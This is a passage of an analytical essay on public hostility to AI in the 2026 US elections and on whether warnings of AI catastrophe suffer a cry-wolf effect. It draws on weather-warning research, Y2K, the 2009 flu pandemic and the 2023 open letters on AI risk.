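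Blue Rose also combined experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example script says that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that corporations will keep the profits. It then guarantees a new job to anyone AI replaces, along with protected income of up to $250,000, free high-quality healthcare and a secure home. Some of the effect must come from those promises, since a viewer could like guaranteed healthcare without feeling anything about AI. In a real campaign, an opponent would also ask about the cost.

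### Whether politicians will organise the anger

*Artificial Debates*, a blog post by a writer from Hungary, argues under the heading "Artificial Populism" that opinion can stay diffuse for years until somebody has an interest in organising it. The writer expects an opportunistic political force, not a spontaneous revolt by citizens. That force would notice the hostility to AI, build a professional movement around it, and demand a ban instead of careful regulation.

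The post gives three reasons. Radical messages spread more easily than moderate ones, so a promise to stop AI from taking jobs will beat a promise of retraining. Many voters are already persuaded and only need a movement to join. And the public has heard that AI risks unemployment, inequality and even extinction but hasn't heard a good case for it, so a populist can ask why anyone is building it and get no convincing answer. The post also points out that the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years, although many people liked it.

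The second reason is the weakest. The post relies on a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, in which 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Two of the survey's groups, the "Alarmed Populists" and the "Disengaged Traditionalists", make up 45% of the population, and the writer expects them to mobilise as soon as a movement appears. But only 31% of the Disengaged Traditionalists have ever used AI, and people who pay little attention to a subject are usually hard to mobilise around it.

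El-Sayed comes closest to the politician whom the post predicts. During the Michigan primary, El-Sayed released a plan that combined regulation with public ownership and went further than Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. El-Sayed then won the Senate seat. But El-Sayed ran as the candidate of an established party, with a platform that covered many issues besides AI, and Democrats with quite different politics won on the same night. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over AI because so many types of Democrat won with so little consensus.

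In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht predicted something more orderly than "rampant populism everywhere", with Democrats running against big technology companies over jobs and Republicans defending their coalition by pointing to growth and new blue-collar work. Democrats did run against the companies, but over tax breaks and electricity bills as much as jobs. Republicans were less united than Leicht expected, since some attacked data centres or sued AI companies themselves.

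### The case that people are wary but not enraged

Industry-backed groups argued before the election that people don't hate AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the polls support much of what they said.

Even Blue Rose concedes that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". In its polling, 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic, but 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its long-term impact on society as a whole. Attitudes that change this much with the wording are probably not very firm. Blue Rose also ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though no other issue had risen as much in a year. In October's ABC News poll, too, only a minority held strongly negative views of AI, which suggests that most of the public is doubtful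 rather than angry.

The sceptical case is weaker on two points. It depends on AI staying low among voters' concerns, but AI's ranking has been rising. It also doesn't explain much of the opposition to data centres, which is strong, lopsided and recent. People with mild views on AI in general can still be furious about a particular data centre.

### Protest, boycotts and violence

People have also opposed AI outside elections. The Substack essay lists union campaigns against replacing workers with AI, lawsuits over copyright and privacy, and a taste for human-made journalism and art. Students have booed speakers who praised AI, and Merchant thinks they did so because they see AI closing off their futures.

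None of this shows how many people are involved. A boycott large enough to matter should reduce chatbot use, but use has kept growing. Some people may have switched between companies' products in protest, which would not show up in total use. The most effective known protest within the industry came from a much smaller group, the OpenAI employees whose objections cost Leading the Future $25 million.

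The press also linked violent incidents in the spring of 2026 to hostility to AI. Whatever the attackers' motives, such incidents are poor evidence of public opinion, because a few people can commit violence over a cause that almost nobody shares, and most people who dislike AI would never consider violence.

### Applying the four tests

General attitudes to AI worsened around 2023, and most surveys using random samples do not show a further decline since then. Young adults and Democrats are clear exceptions. Attitudes to local data centres have also clearly worsened, and the best-documented cases are Virginia and Wisconsin.

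AI has become more salient since 2024, when most voters were not thinking about it. In the polls of October 2026, the share who put it first among issues ranged from under 0.5% to 3%, depending on the question. That rise is enough to pass the test as worded, but AI is still far from being a leading issue. Much of its importance may come through jobs and household bills, which people would name instead.

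The polling on blame suggests populism but does not establish it. Nearly half of Americans say that those who lead AI development do not represent their interests, and majorities tell Blue Rose that the country is rigged and that AI companies should pay for lost jobs. None of these questions measures the belief that a self-serving few are imposing AI on everyone else, which Sun's definition requires. People can also want companies to pay for the damage they cause without being populists, as many do with polluters. Campaign money further weakens a simple populist reading, because the best-funded pro-regulation group drew on the fortune of an AI company. The fight in New York was therefore partly between two sections of the same elite.

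Voters clearly acted on their opposition to data centres in the local votes, but evidence that they did so in the congressional elections is much harder to find. Many of the same people voted in both on the same day, and many Republicans evidently voted against data centres while supporting the party whose president champions them. They acted on the grievance when the ballot offered a way to do so and otherwise voted as usual.

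AI has opponents on both left and right, as one would expect of a populist movement, because a conflict between the people and an elite cuts across the old parties. But this breadth is weak evidence of populism, since noise and higher bills annoy conservatives and liberals alike. Fear of extinction is also evenly spread, and in a September poll 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. General concern about AI, however, has been diverging by party, and Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. If that continues, hostility to AI may become a partisan Democratic position, which would make it easier to turn into law under a Democratic Congress but harder to present as the cause of the whole people.

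By these tests, there is a real backlash against data centres, which includes populist language, and a wider unease about AI that politicians have begun to use. The Democrats who campaigned on that unease will soon share responsibility for what happens next. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge whether politicians managed to do anything about AI. A party that campaigned against a rigged system is politically vulnerable if voters decide it has become part of one.

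## What false alarms do to trust in weather warnings and other fields

Voters can judge politicians by what they deliver, but people who warn of unlikely disasters are harder to judge, because the disaster usually doesn't happen even when the warning was sensible. To judge them fairly, listeners need to know how likely they said the disaster was and how much the precautions would have cost.

### When a warning is worth acting on

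Weather forecasters have a standard rule for uncertain warnings. Suppose precautions cost C and prevent a loss of L, and the chance of the bad event is p. Someone who takes precautions pays C whatever happens, while someone who does nothing loses pL on average. Precautions are the better choice when pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to the hillside, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he always called when the chance was close to 10%, about 90% of his calls would be false alarms. The villagers stopped coming after two or three,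 and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy may have overestimated how rational they were.

Some people who worry about AI use the same arithmetic to defend frequent warnings. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, villagers can respond to up to 99 false alarms for each real attack and be no worse off than if they had ignored every alarm. On this view, people who treat one unfulfilled warning as a disgrace discourage others from raising worthwhile alarms. The argument depends on the precautions being effective and much less burdensome than the loss they prevent. If a precaution is a fifth as bad as that loss, responding to only four false alarms is worth it for each real attack.

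Listeners also have their own cost-loss ratios. Suppose the ratio is 1:100 for a shepherd, who owns most of the sheep, and 1:10 for the neighbours. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd should call for help, because 5% is more than 1%, but the neighbours should stay at home, because it is less than 10%. An outsider might mistake this for a cry-wolf effect, even though the neighbours may fully believe the shepherd. The shepherd could offer to pay the neighbours for their time, or state the odds and let them decide. Roulston and Smith favour stating the odds, because a forecaster who only says "act now" has to guess both the listeners' ratios and their patience with false alarms.

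### How far trust should fall

Suppose a listener thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a good forecaster or a useless one. When a good forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, the true chance is 10%. When the forecaster is useless, the true chance is 1% whatever the forecast. The stranger gives ten separate warnings of a 10% chance, and no disaster happens. The probability of this is 35% if the stranger is a good forecaster (0.9^10) and 90% if the stranger is a useless one (0.99^10). The listener's confidence that the stranger is a good forecaster should therefore fall from 50% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.90), or about 28%.

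If the stranger had instead given a single unfulfilled warning of a 90% chance, trust should have fallen to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%. About 24 unfulfilled warnings of a 10% chance would lower trust as much.

Falling trust also changes what the listener should do. At first, the listener should take the stranger's 10% warning to mean a 5.5% chance, halfway between the 10% implied by a good forecaster and the 1% implied by a useless one. After ten warnings with no event, the same warning implies only a 3.5% chance. A listener with a cost-loss ratio of 1:20 should therefore act on the first warning but ignore the eleventh, while one with a ratio of 1:50 should act on both. Some cry-wolf effects may thus be reasonable even when nobody has lied.

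A single disaster would more than make up for the ten quiet outcomes, raising trust from 28% to 79%, because a disaster is ten times as likely after a good forecaster's 10% warning as after a useless forecaster's. Someone who warns of human extinction can lose credibility as quiet years pass but cannot win it back through the main prediction, since nobody would survive to see that the warning was correct. Listeners can check only intermediate predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date or what smaller accidents will happen first.

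### Experiments with shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In one design, volunteers received three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and self-protection as separate responses to false alarms, and designed a further experiment to distinguish between them.

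In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) tested how false alarms affect decisions by asking students to play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. A computer program advised some students to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. Half of these students also saw the chance of freezing each night. LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students, including a comparison group who received only a temperature forecast.

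The table shows how each threshold performed. Eighteen of the 60 nights were freezing. A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what students did, and higher scores mean they followed it more.

| Threshold for advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
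| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But it was highest for an adviser that missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students hardly followed that adviser. Trust was therefore a poor indicator of how good the advice was and whether people would follow it. The effect was also small, with trust differing by less than half a point on a six-point scale between the least and most trusted advisers.

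LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, found that telling students the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, the best given the costs, including that chance raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. The researchers describe false alarms as only one of many likely reasons why people ignore weather warnings.

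LeClerc also reviews research on alarms in other fields, where the evidence of harm is stronger. People respond more slowly to an alarm that is often wrong, and studies of ship's officers in training, medical diagnosis and car warning systems suggest the same. Some people respond to every alarm or to none. Others match their responses to the alarm's record, so that they respond to about 30% of alarms if about 30% are genuine. The cost-loss rule rarely justifies such matching, because if all the alarms are equally reliable, a person should respond to all of them or to none.

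Unlike most of the public, operators and experimental volunteers get a rapid series of alarms with a clear result after each, so they can learn within an hour how reliable an alarm is. Residents of a county that receives two or three tornado warnings a year would need many years to learn as much.

### Two hurricanes that missed

In July 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered people to leave the coast as Hurricane Bertha approached. The storm came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two months later the governor gave an almost identical order for Hurricane Fran, which also struck North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes interviews that the geographer Kirstin Dow conducted with Susan Cutter within two weeks of Fran. They interviewed coastal residents, including 271 in the South Carolina resorts of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

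More residents left for Fran (60%) than for Bertha (42%), the opposite of what we would expect if the first false alarm had made them complacent. This does not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Fran was stronger and even more people might have left if Bertha had never threatened them. But three-quarters of residents did the same thing both times. Most of those who said they would stay put in a future hurricane thought their homes were safe, and few blamed earlier false alarms.

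Residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source more than twice as often as the governor's office. Of those who said that leaving next time would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. Dow concludes that crying wolf played only a minor part in decisions to leave but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. The interviews did not measure officials' credibility before Bertha, so it is clearer that their credibility was low than that it had fallen. Even so, residents evidently still took hurricanes seriously but relied on sources other than the governor for information about the danger.

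A hurricane warning is also a mild false alarm if the storm devastates the neighbouring state instead. Residents of South Carolina could see on television that the hurricane was real and had nearly hit them. Residents of Carnation, Washington, had no such confirmation when their evacuation alarm repeatedly sounded for no reason. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she no longer trusted the alarm and would wait to see whether it was real. An alarm that sounds when there is no danger resembles the useless forecaster, and people are right to lose trust in it faster than in a forecast that narrowly misses.

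### Why the tornado studies disagree

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The most worrying evidence on their effects comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. It compares tornado casualties from 1986 onwards between areas with higher and lower false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that prove false), allowing for factors such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. A ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, goes with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

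If false alarms cause those deaths, it is presumably because they make people less likely to take shelter. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone's behaviour, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the records do not capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 places within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, asked what they had done, and compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio. For every 10-point increase in the ratio, the odds that a person had done anything to protect themselves or their property fell by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell by about 39%.

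Those effects are large, but Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution. On average, only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part. They also compared only 17 places, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result.

The study's other main finding, that people did not know how many false alarms their county had, is harder to reconcile with the fable. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. People's ratings did not predict whether they had taken action. People also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41% described a justified warning of an event that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning that should not have been issued. Some of the second group suspected forecasters of lying.

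Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found an even larger gap between perceived and actual false alarm rates. In four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, respondents estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The actual figure for their counties was 87% to 88%. People's estimates were unrelated to their county's actual rate, and that rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken protective action, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

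A plausible explanation is that people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often. Lim and colleagues' finding about the actual false alarm ratio is also weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. For about 30% of respondents, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false, and the ratio was nearly as high in most other counties. If people stop paying attention well before 80% of warnings are false, a study cannot easily detect an effect by comparing counties with ratios of 80% and 100%.

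Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, report results closer to the usual theory. In a large regional survey, people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. People's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the record of warnings where they lived. Those impressions covered both false alarms and tornadoes that struck without warning, which may be why they followed the record more closely than the estimates in the other surveys did.

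| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official record | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where false alarms are common |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official record and people's ratings | Recent behaviour, as people reported it | Less action where the official ratio is high; ratings make no difference |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions of accuracy | Intentions in an imaginary tornado | Less trust, and less intention to act, among people who think warnings inaccurate |
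| Lim and colleagues | Official record and people's estimates | Past behaviour, as people recalled it | Official ratio makes no difference; slightly more action among people who perceive more false alarms |

The studies conflict partly because they compare different things. People's estimates of how many false alarms there have been are a poor guide to the actual number, so a study of estimates cannot confirm or refute one based on official records. Intentions are also a poor substitute for behaviour, because it is easier to say you would heed another warning than to get up at three in the morning for the fourth time. When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would react to a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% agreed that they would be more critical of it. People mostly said they would feel relief and gratitude,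 and no more anger than during the warning itself.

The two studies that link official records to casualties or to recent behaviour both suggest that frequent false alarms do some harm. It is unclear how they could when people don't know how frequent the false alarms are. Residents may form habits without keeping count, or copy neighbours who have stopped taking shelter. Some other feature of those counties may instead explain both the false alarms and the inaction. False alarms probably have a moderate effect on behaviour, but this is unproven, and the evidence for a collapse of trust is poor.

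Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, from an Australian research centre, says that experts came to take "warning fatigue" for granted. More recently, *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a University College London briefing, distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones. If people understand why a false alarm happened, their response to the next warning usually does not decline. But when false alarms make up a large share of warnings, the warnings become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

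### Fewer warnings, or warnings with odds

If false alarms do reduce compliance, forecasters might save more lives by issuing fewer warnings. Roulston and Smith work out the best threshold, meaning the probability at which forecasters start to issue warnings. In their simplest model, the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold, so everyone obeys if forecasters warn only when they are certain, and one person in ten obeys if they start warning at 10%. The model also assumes that forecasts of every probability from 0% to 100% are equally common.

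Without any warnings, the average loss is then half of L. Warnings issued when the probability is above a threshold t cover (1 − t²)/2 of L, but only a share t of people act on them. If precautions cost almost nothing, the average loss is ½ − t(1 − t²)/2 as a share of L, which is smallest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. Under the ordinary cost-loss rule, the threshold would be close to zero. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which makes sense if many people are impatient with false alarms.

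American tornado forecasters have made a similar change. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their threshold for issuing warnings without getting better at predicting tornadoes. They now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit, because tornadoes are more likely to kill people in areas where false alarms are more common than average.

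Raising the threshold helps much less when the danger is rare. Roulston and Smith also model a case in which forecasters can almost never be confident and the public responds only to near-certainty. The best threshold then reduces losses by less than 5%, because confident forecasts are so infrequent.

Forecasters can also keep the warning threshold low and tell people the odds. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* summarises two experiments that compared the standard American tornado warning, which gives no probability, with five formats that do. People who saw the probabilities understood the risk better and trusted the warning more. However, even accurate odds can make people less careful than they should be when the odds are low. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with icy roads, students who saw a 17% to 23% chance of freezing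 salted the roads less often than students who saw only the temperature, even though salting was the right choice.

### Y2K and the 2009 flu pandemic

Many early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so their software could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and other essential systems might fail when the date changed. Programmers spent years repairing the software, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars worldwide. Governments shared advice through an international centre, and American and Russian officers monitored missile warnings together in case a computer error looked like an attack. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the "Y2K bug" became a standard example of needless panic despite these preparations.

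The Y2K bug caused real errors. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and so gave some of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is harder to say whether the world needed to spend so much on preparing. Italy and some other countries prepared far less than the United States and had few serious failures. Their experience suggests that some of the money achieved little, although they may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, and they could fix small faults as they appeared.

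Evidence that money was wasted on Y2K repairs would not show that the warning was wrong. Under the cost-loss rule, repairs costing $300 billion would have been worth it if they removed a 10% chance of losses above $3 trillion. Most Y2K warnings also described what would happen if nobody fixed the software. People did fix it, so the quiet New Year could not show whether the predictions were accurate. The predictions could be tested only in places that ignored the warning, and only imperfectly.

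In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of swine flu, a new H1N1 influenza virus. British planners prepared for a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, but the official death count there was still below 500 the following spring. Several governments were left with millions of doses of vaccine that their citizens did not want. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national authorities of exaggerating the danger, and critics pointed out that some of the WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies. A review committee later criticised parts of the WHO's response but found no evidence of wrongdoing.

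Precaution explains less of this outcome than it does for Y2K. In many countries, the vaccine arrived too late to prevent most infections. The world was mainly lucky that the virus was mild for most people and that many older people already had some immunity. The alarm was also not entirely false. There was a pandemic, and researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths.

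The public remembered the worst case as a prediction. A worst case without a probability is hard to judge as right or wrong, because the planners could say afterwards that they had never expected it, and critics could reply that the planners had frightened people with it. People were already disappointed with the forecast, and accusations about drug companies then made them suspicious of the motives behind it.

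### Dangers that are rare and do not repeat

A tornado warning names a place and usually expires within the hour, so by the next day everyone can find out whether there was a tornado. A warning that AI might cause human extinction within decades can't be checked that quickly, and quiet years are weak evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over 50 years, with the same risk every year, and a listener thinks it equally likely that this forecast is right or that there is no danger at all. After three quiet years, the listener's trust in the forecast should fall from 50% to 49.8%. Anyone who loses trust much faster must be responding to something else, such as the speaker's motives or a more specific prediction that failed.

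The public is unlikely to consult that record. Residents of the south-eastern United States underestimated their false alarm ratio by almost 50 points, and Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather forecasters perceived fewer false alarms. Trust may therefore affect how people remember past warnings, as well as being affected by those memories. Similarly, people who already distrust AI companies may remember failed predictions that nobody made, while people who trust a particular scientist may forgive real ones. If survey respondents said that AI experts had raised false alarms, their answers would therefore be poor evidence that false alarms had caused their distrust.

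The hurricane interviews probably apply to AI more directly than the tornado statistics do. Coastal residents distrusted the governor's orders but still feared hurricanes, because they could check the danger with a source they trusted more. Similarly, people who stopped believing AI executives could still fear AI if they continued to believe independent researchers. But people have less evidence to check for themselves when the danger is a future AI system than when it is a storm on a weather map.

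Research on whether people obey warnings applies least of all to AI. A family can go to the basement within a minute without anyone's permission, but no household can take shelter from a dangerous AI system. The main precautions are laws and company decisions, so a warning can succeed by persuading a few officials even if most people do nothing, and it can fail even if most people believe it. The relevant cost-loss ratio is therefore that of a government or a company, and a company that expects large profits from AI has far more to lose by stopping than a villager has by running up a hill after a warning.

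Waiting for stronger evidence is also riskier with extinction than with tornadoes. When forecasters miss a tornado, they can study what went wrong and adjust the warning threshold before the next one. Nobody could learn from missing an extinction, which is a reason to accept more false alarms about it than about any storm. But those false alarms would also make the catastrophe more likely if they led officials to stop listening, and experiments with icy-road warnings can't show how many false alarms that would take.

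## The open letters of 2023 and the search for failed predictions

Repeated warnings about AI can have caused a cry-wolf effect only if some of them were false alarms. People who accuse the warners of raising false alarms usually mean the warnings of spring 2023, when two short public statements brought the idea of an AI catastrophe from research circles to the front pages. Neither statement contains a prediction that could have failed by now.

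### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they did not agree to it quickly, governments should impose it. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and funding for safety research.

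The letter's main factual claims were that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and that companies were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. Its most alarming passages were questions, such as whether to automate all jobs or to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. It gave no dates or probabilities, and did not say that GPT-4 or its successor would cause a disaster.

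On the day the letter became news, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Anyone could add a name online, so the total is a poor measure of expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that pranksters put false names on the list after the letter leaked early, and that not every genuine signatory agreed with all of it.

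### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. It proposes no policy and gives no probability or timeframe for extinction. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their most serious worries, and to show them how many others felt the same.

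This time the heads of three leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In its headline, the center said scientists had put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". That goes further than the sentence they signed, because a person can think nuclear war is much more likely and still want governments to work on both.

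### Reception, and what became of the proposals

Politicians took up the extinction statement more readily than the pause. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most advanced AI could do serious or even catastrophic harm.

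Some of the sharpest criticism came from other supporters of regulation. The first work the pause letter cites is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes that year's public warnings as cover for battles between deeply divided factions, some worried about the far future, some about chatbots and deepfakes, and some about revenue.

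Other critics thought the fear was good for business. The historian Lee Vinsel had coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism of a technology that exaggerates its power and so helps to promote it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies the idea to OpenAI ("The paranoia is the marketing") and quotes Brian Merchant, who argued that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. This argument fits the May statement better than the March letter, because chief executives signed the statement, which committed them to nothing, whereas the letter asked them to stop work on their next product. But Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered his new AI company, xAI, so the public had reason to doubt at least one signatory before any prediction could have failed.

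No company agreed to the pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but in May Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. Governments adopted weaker versions of the letter's other requests. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's governor vetoed one safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025.

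By then, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people had begun using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". YouGov's figures suggest that many people stayed worried even as they talked about it less, since 45% of Americans were still concerned about extinction in April 2026. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, went further and dismissed the warnings. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes his declaration in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", which came just after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing.

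### The accusation

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, made the best-known version of the charge in December 2024 while moderating The New York Times' panel *The A.I. Revolution*. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world and people were starting to discount the predictions. The investor Sarah Guo added that people had once thought the same of everything from trains to electricity.

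The political scientist John Mueller has the longest list of failed predictions. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) begins with a British prime minister who warned after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later announced that the end of all life was near and unavoidable, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Alarm then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and when those threats faded, AI remained. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more guarded than Morgenthau because they give probabilities. Some put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% in September 2026, and in his view they could claim to have been 90% right if everyone is still alive in 2036.

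Together, these points make a serious case. Respected people have forecast the end of civilisation for a century and been wrong every time. Today's forecasters have seen several generations of AI released without a catastrophe, and now word their warnings so that no outcome can count against them.

Guo's examples are the weakest part of the argument, because hardly anyone thought trains or electricity would kill everybody. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in public in 1889. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly told them it would not. With AI, many of the field's leading scientists are worried themselves.

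Overpopulation is a better comparison because experts raised that alarm too, and it shows that expert warnings can be wrong. McKenzie (2023), in *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?*, likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most identified with predictions of extinction by AI, to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said the end would come "Sometime in the next 15 years". Reason, a libertarian magazine, responded to the pause letter by citing a geologist's forecast that oil production would peak around 2022 and might even lead to human extinction.

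Lists like these still have two flaws. First, people can only compile them if humanity has survived, so every past prediction of extinction will have failed, whether or not the danger was real. Second, for smaller disasters, compilers tend to pick the predictions that failed. The war that Mueller's prime minister feared did come, and it killed tens of millions of people, though Europe recovered. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts among past panics a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and contrasts it with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, roughly the official count. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone, which includes deaths not recorded as Covid, is about 15 million, close to what the warning predicted.

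A run of failed warnings also lowers the odds that the next one is right by less than it seems to. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. If 20 warnings of the end of civilisation have all failed, the chance that the next is right is 1/22, or about 5%. The rule is crude, and it treats a warning about AI as no different from the others, but 5% would be more than enough to justify cheap precautions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which finds the demand for technological apocalypses much greater than the supply, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should judge it separately.

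Mueller also approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If the world avoided nuclear war this way, the people who warned of one may have helped, as the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug did.

### A public search for failed predictions

Shortly after the panel, a writer who shares the fear of extinction tried to test Roose's charge. The writer first checked several prominent versions of it and found that none cited an actual prediction. The writer then asked on Twitter for examples of a specific forecast of AI catastrophe that had since proved false.

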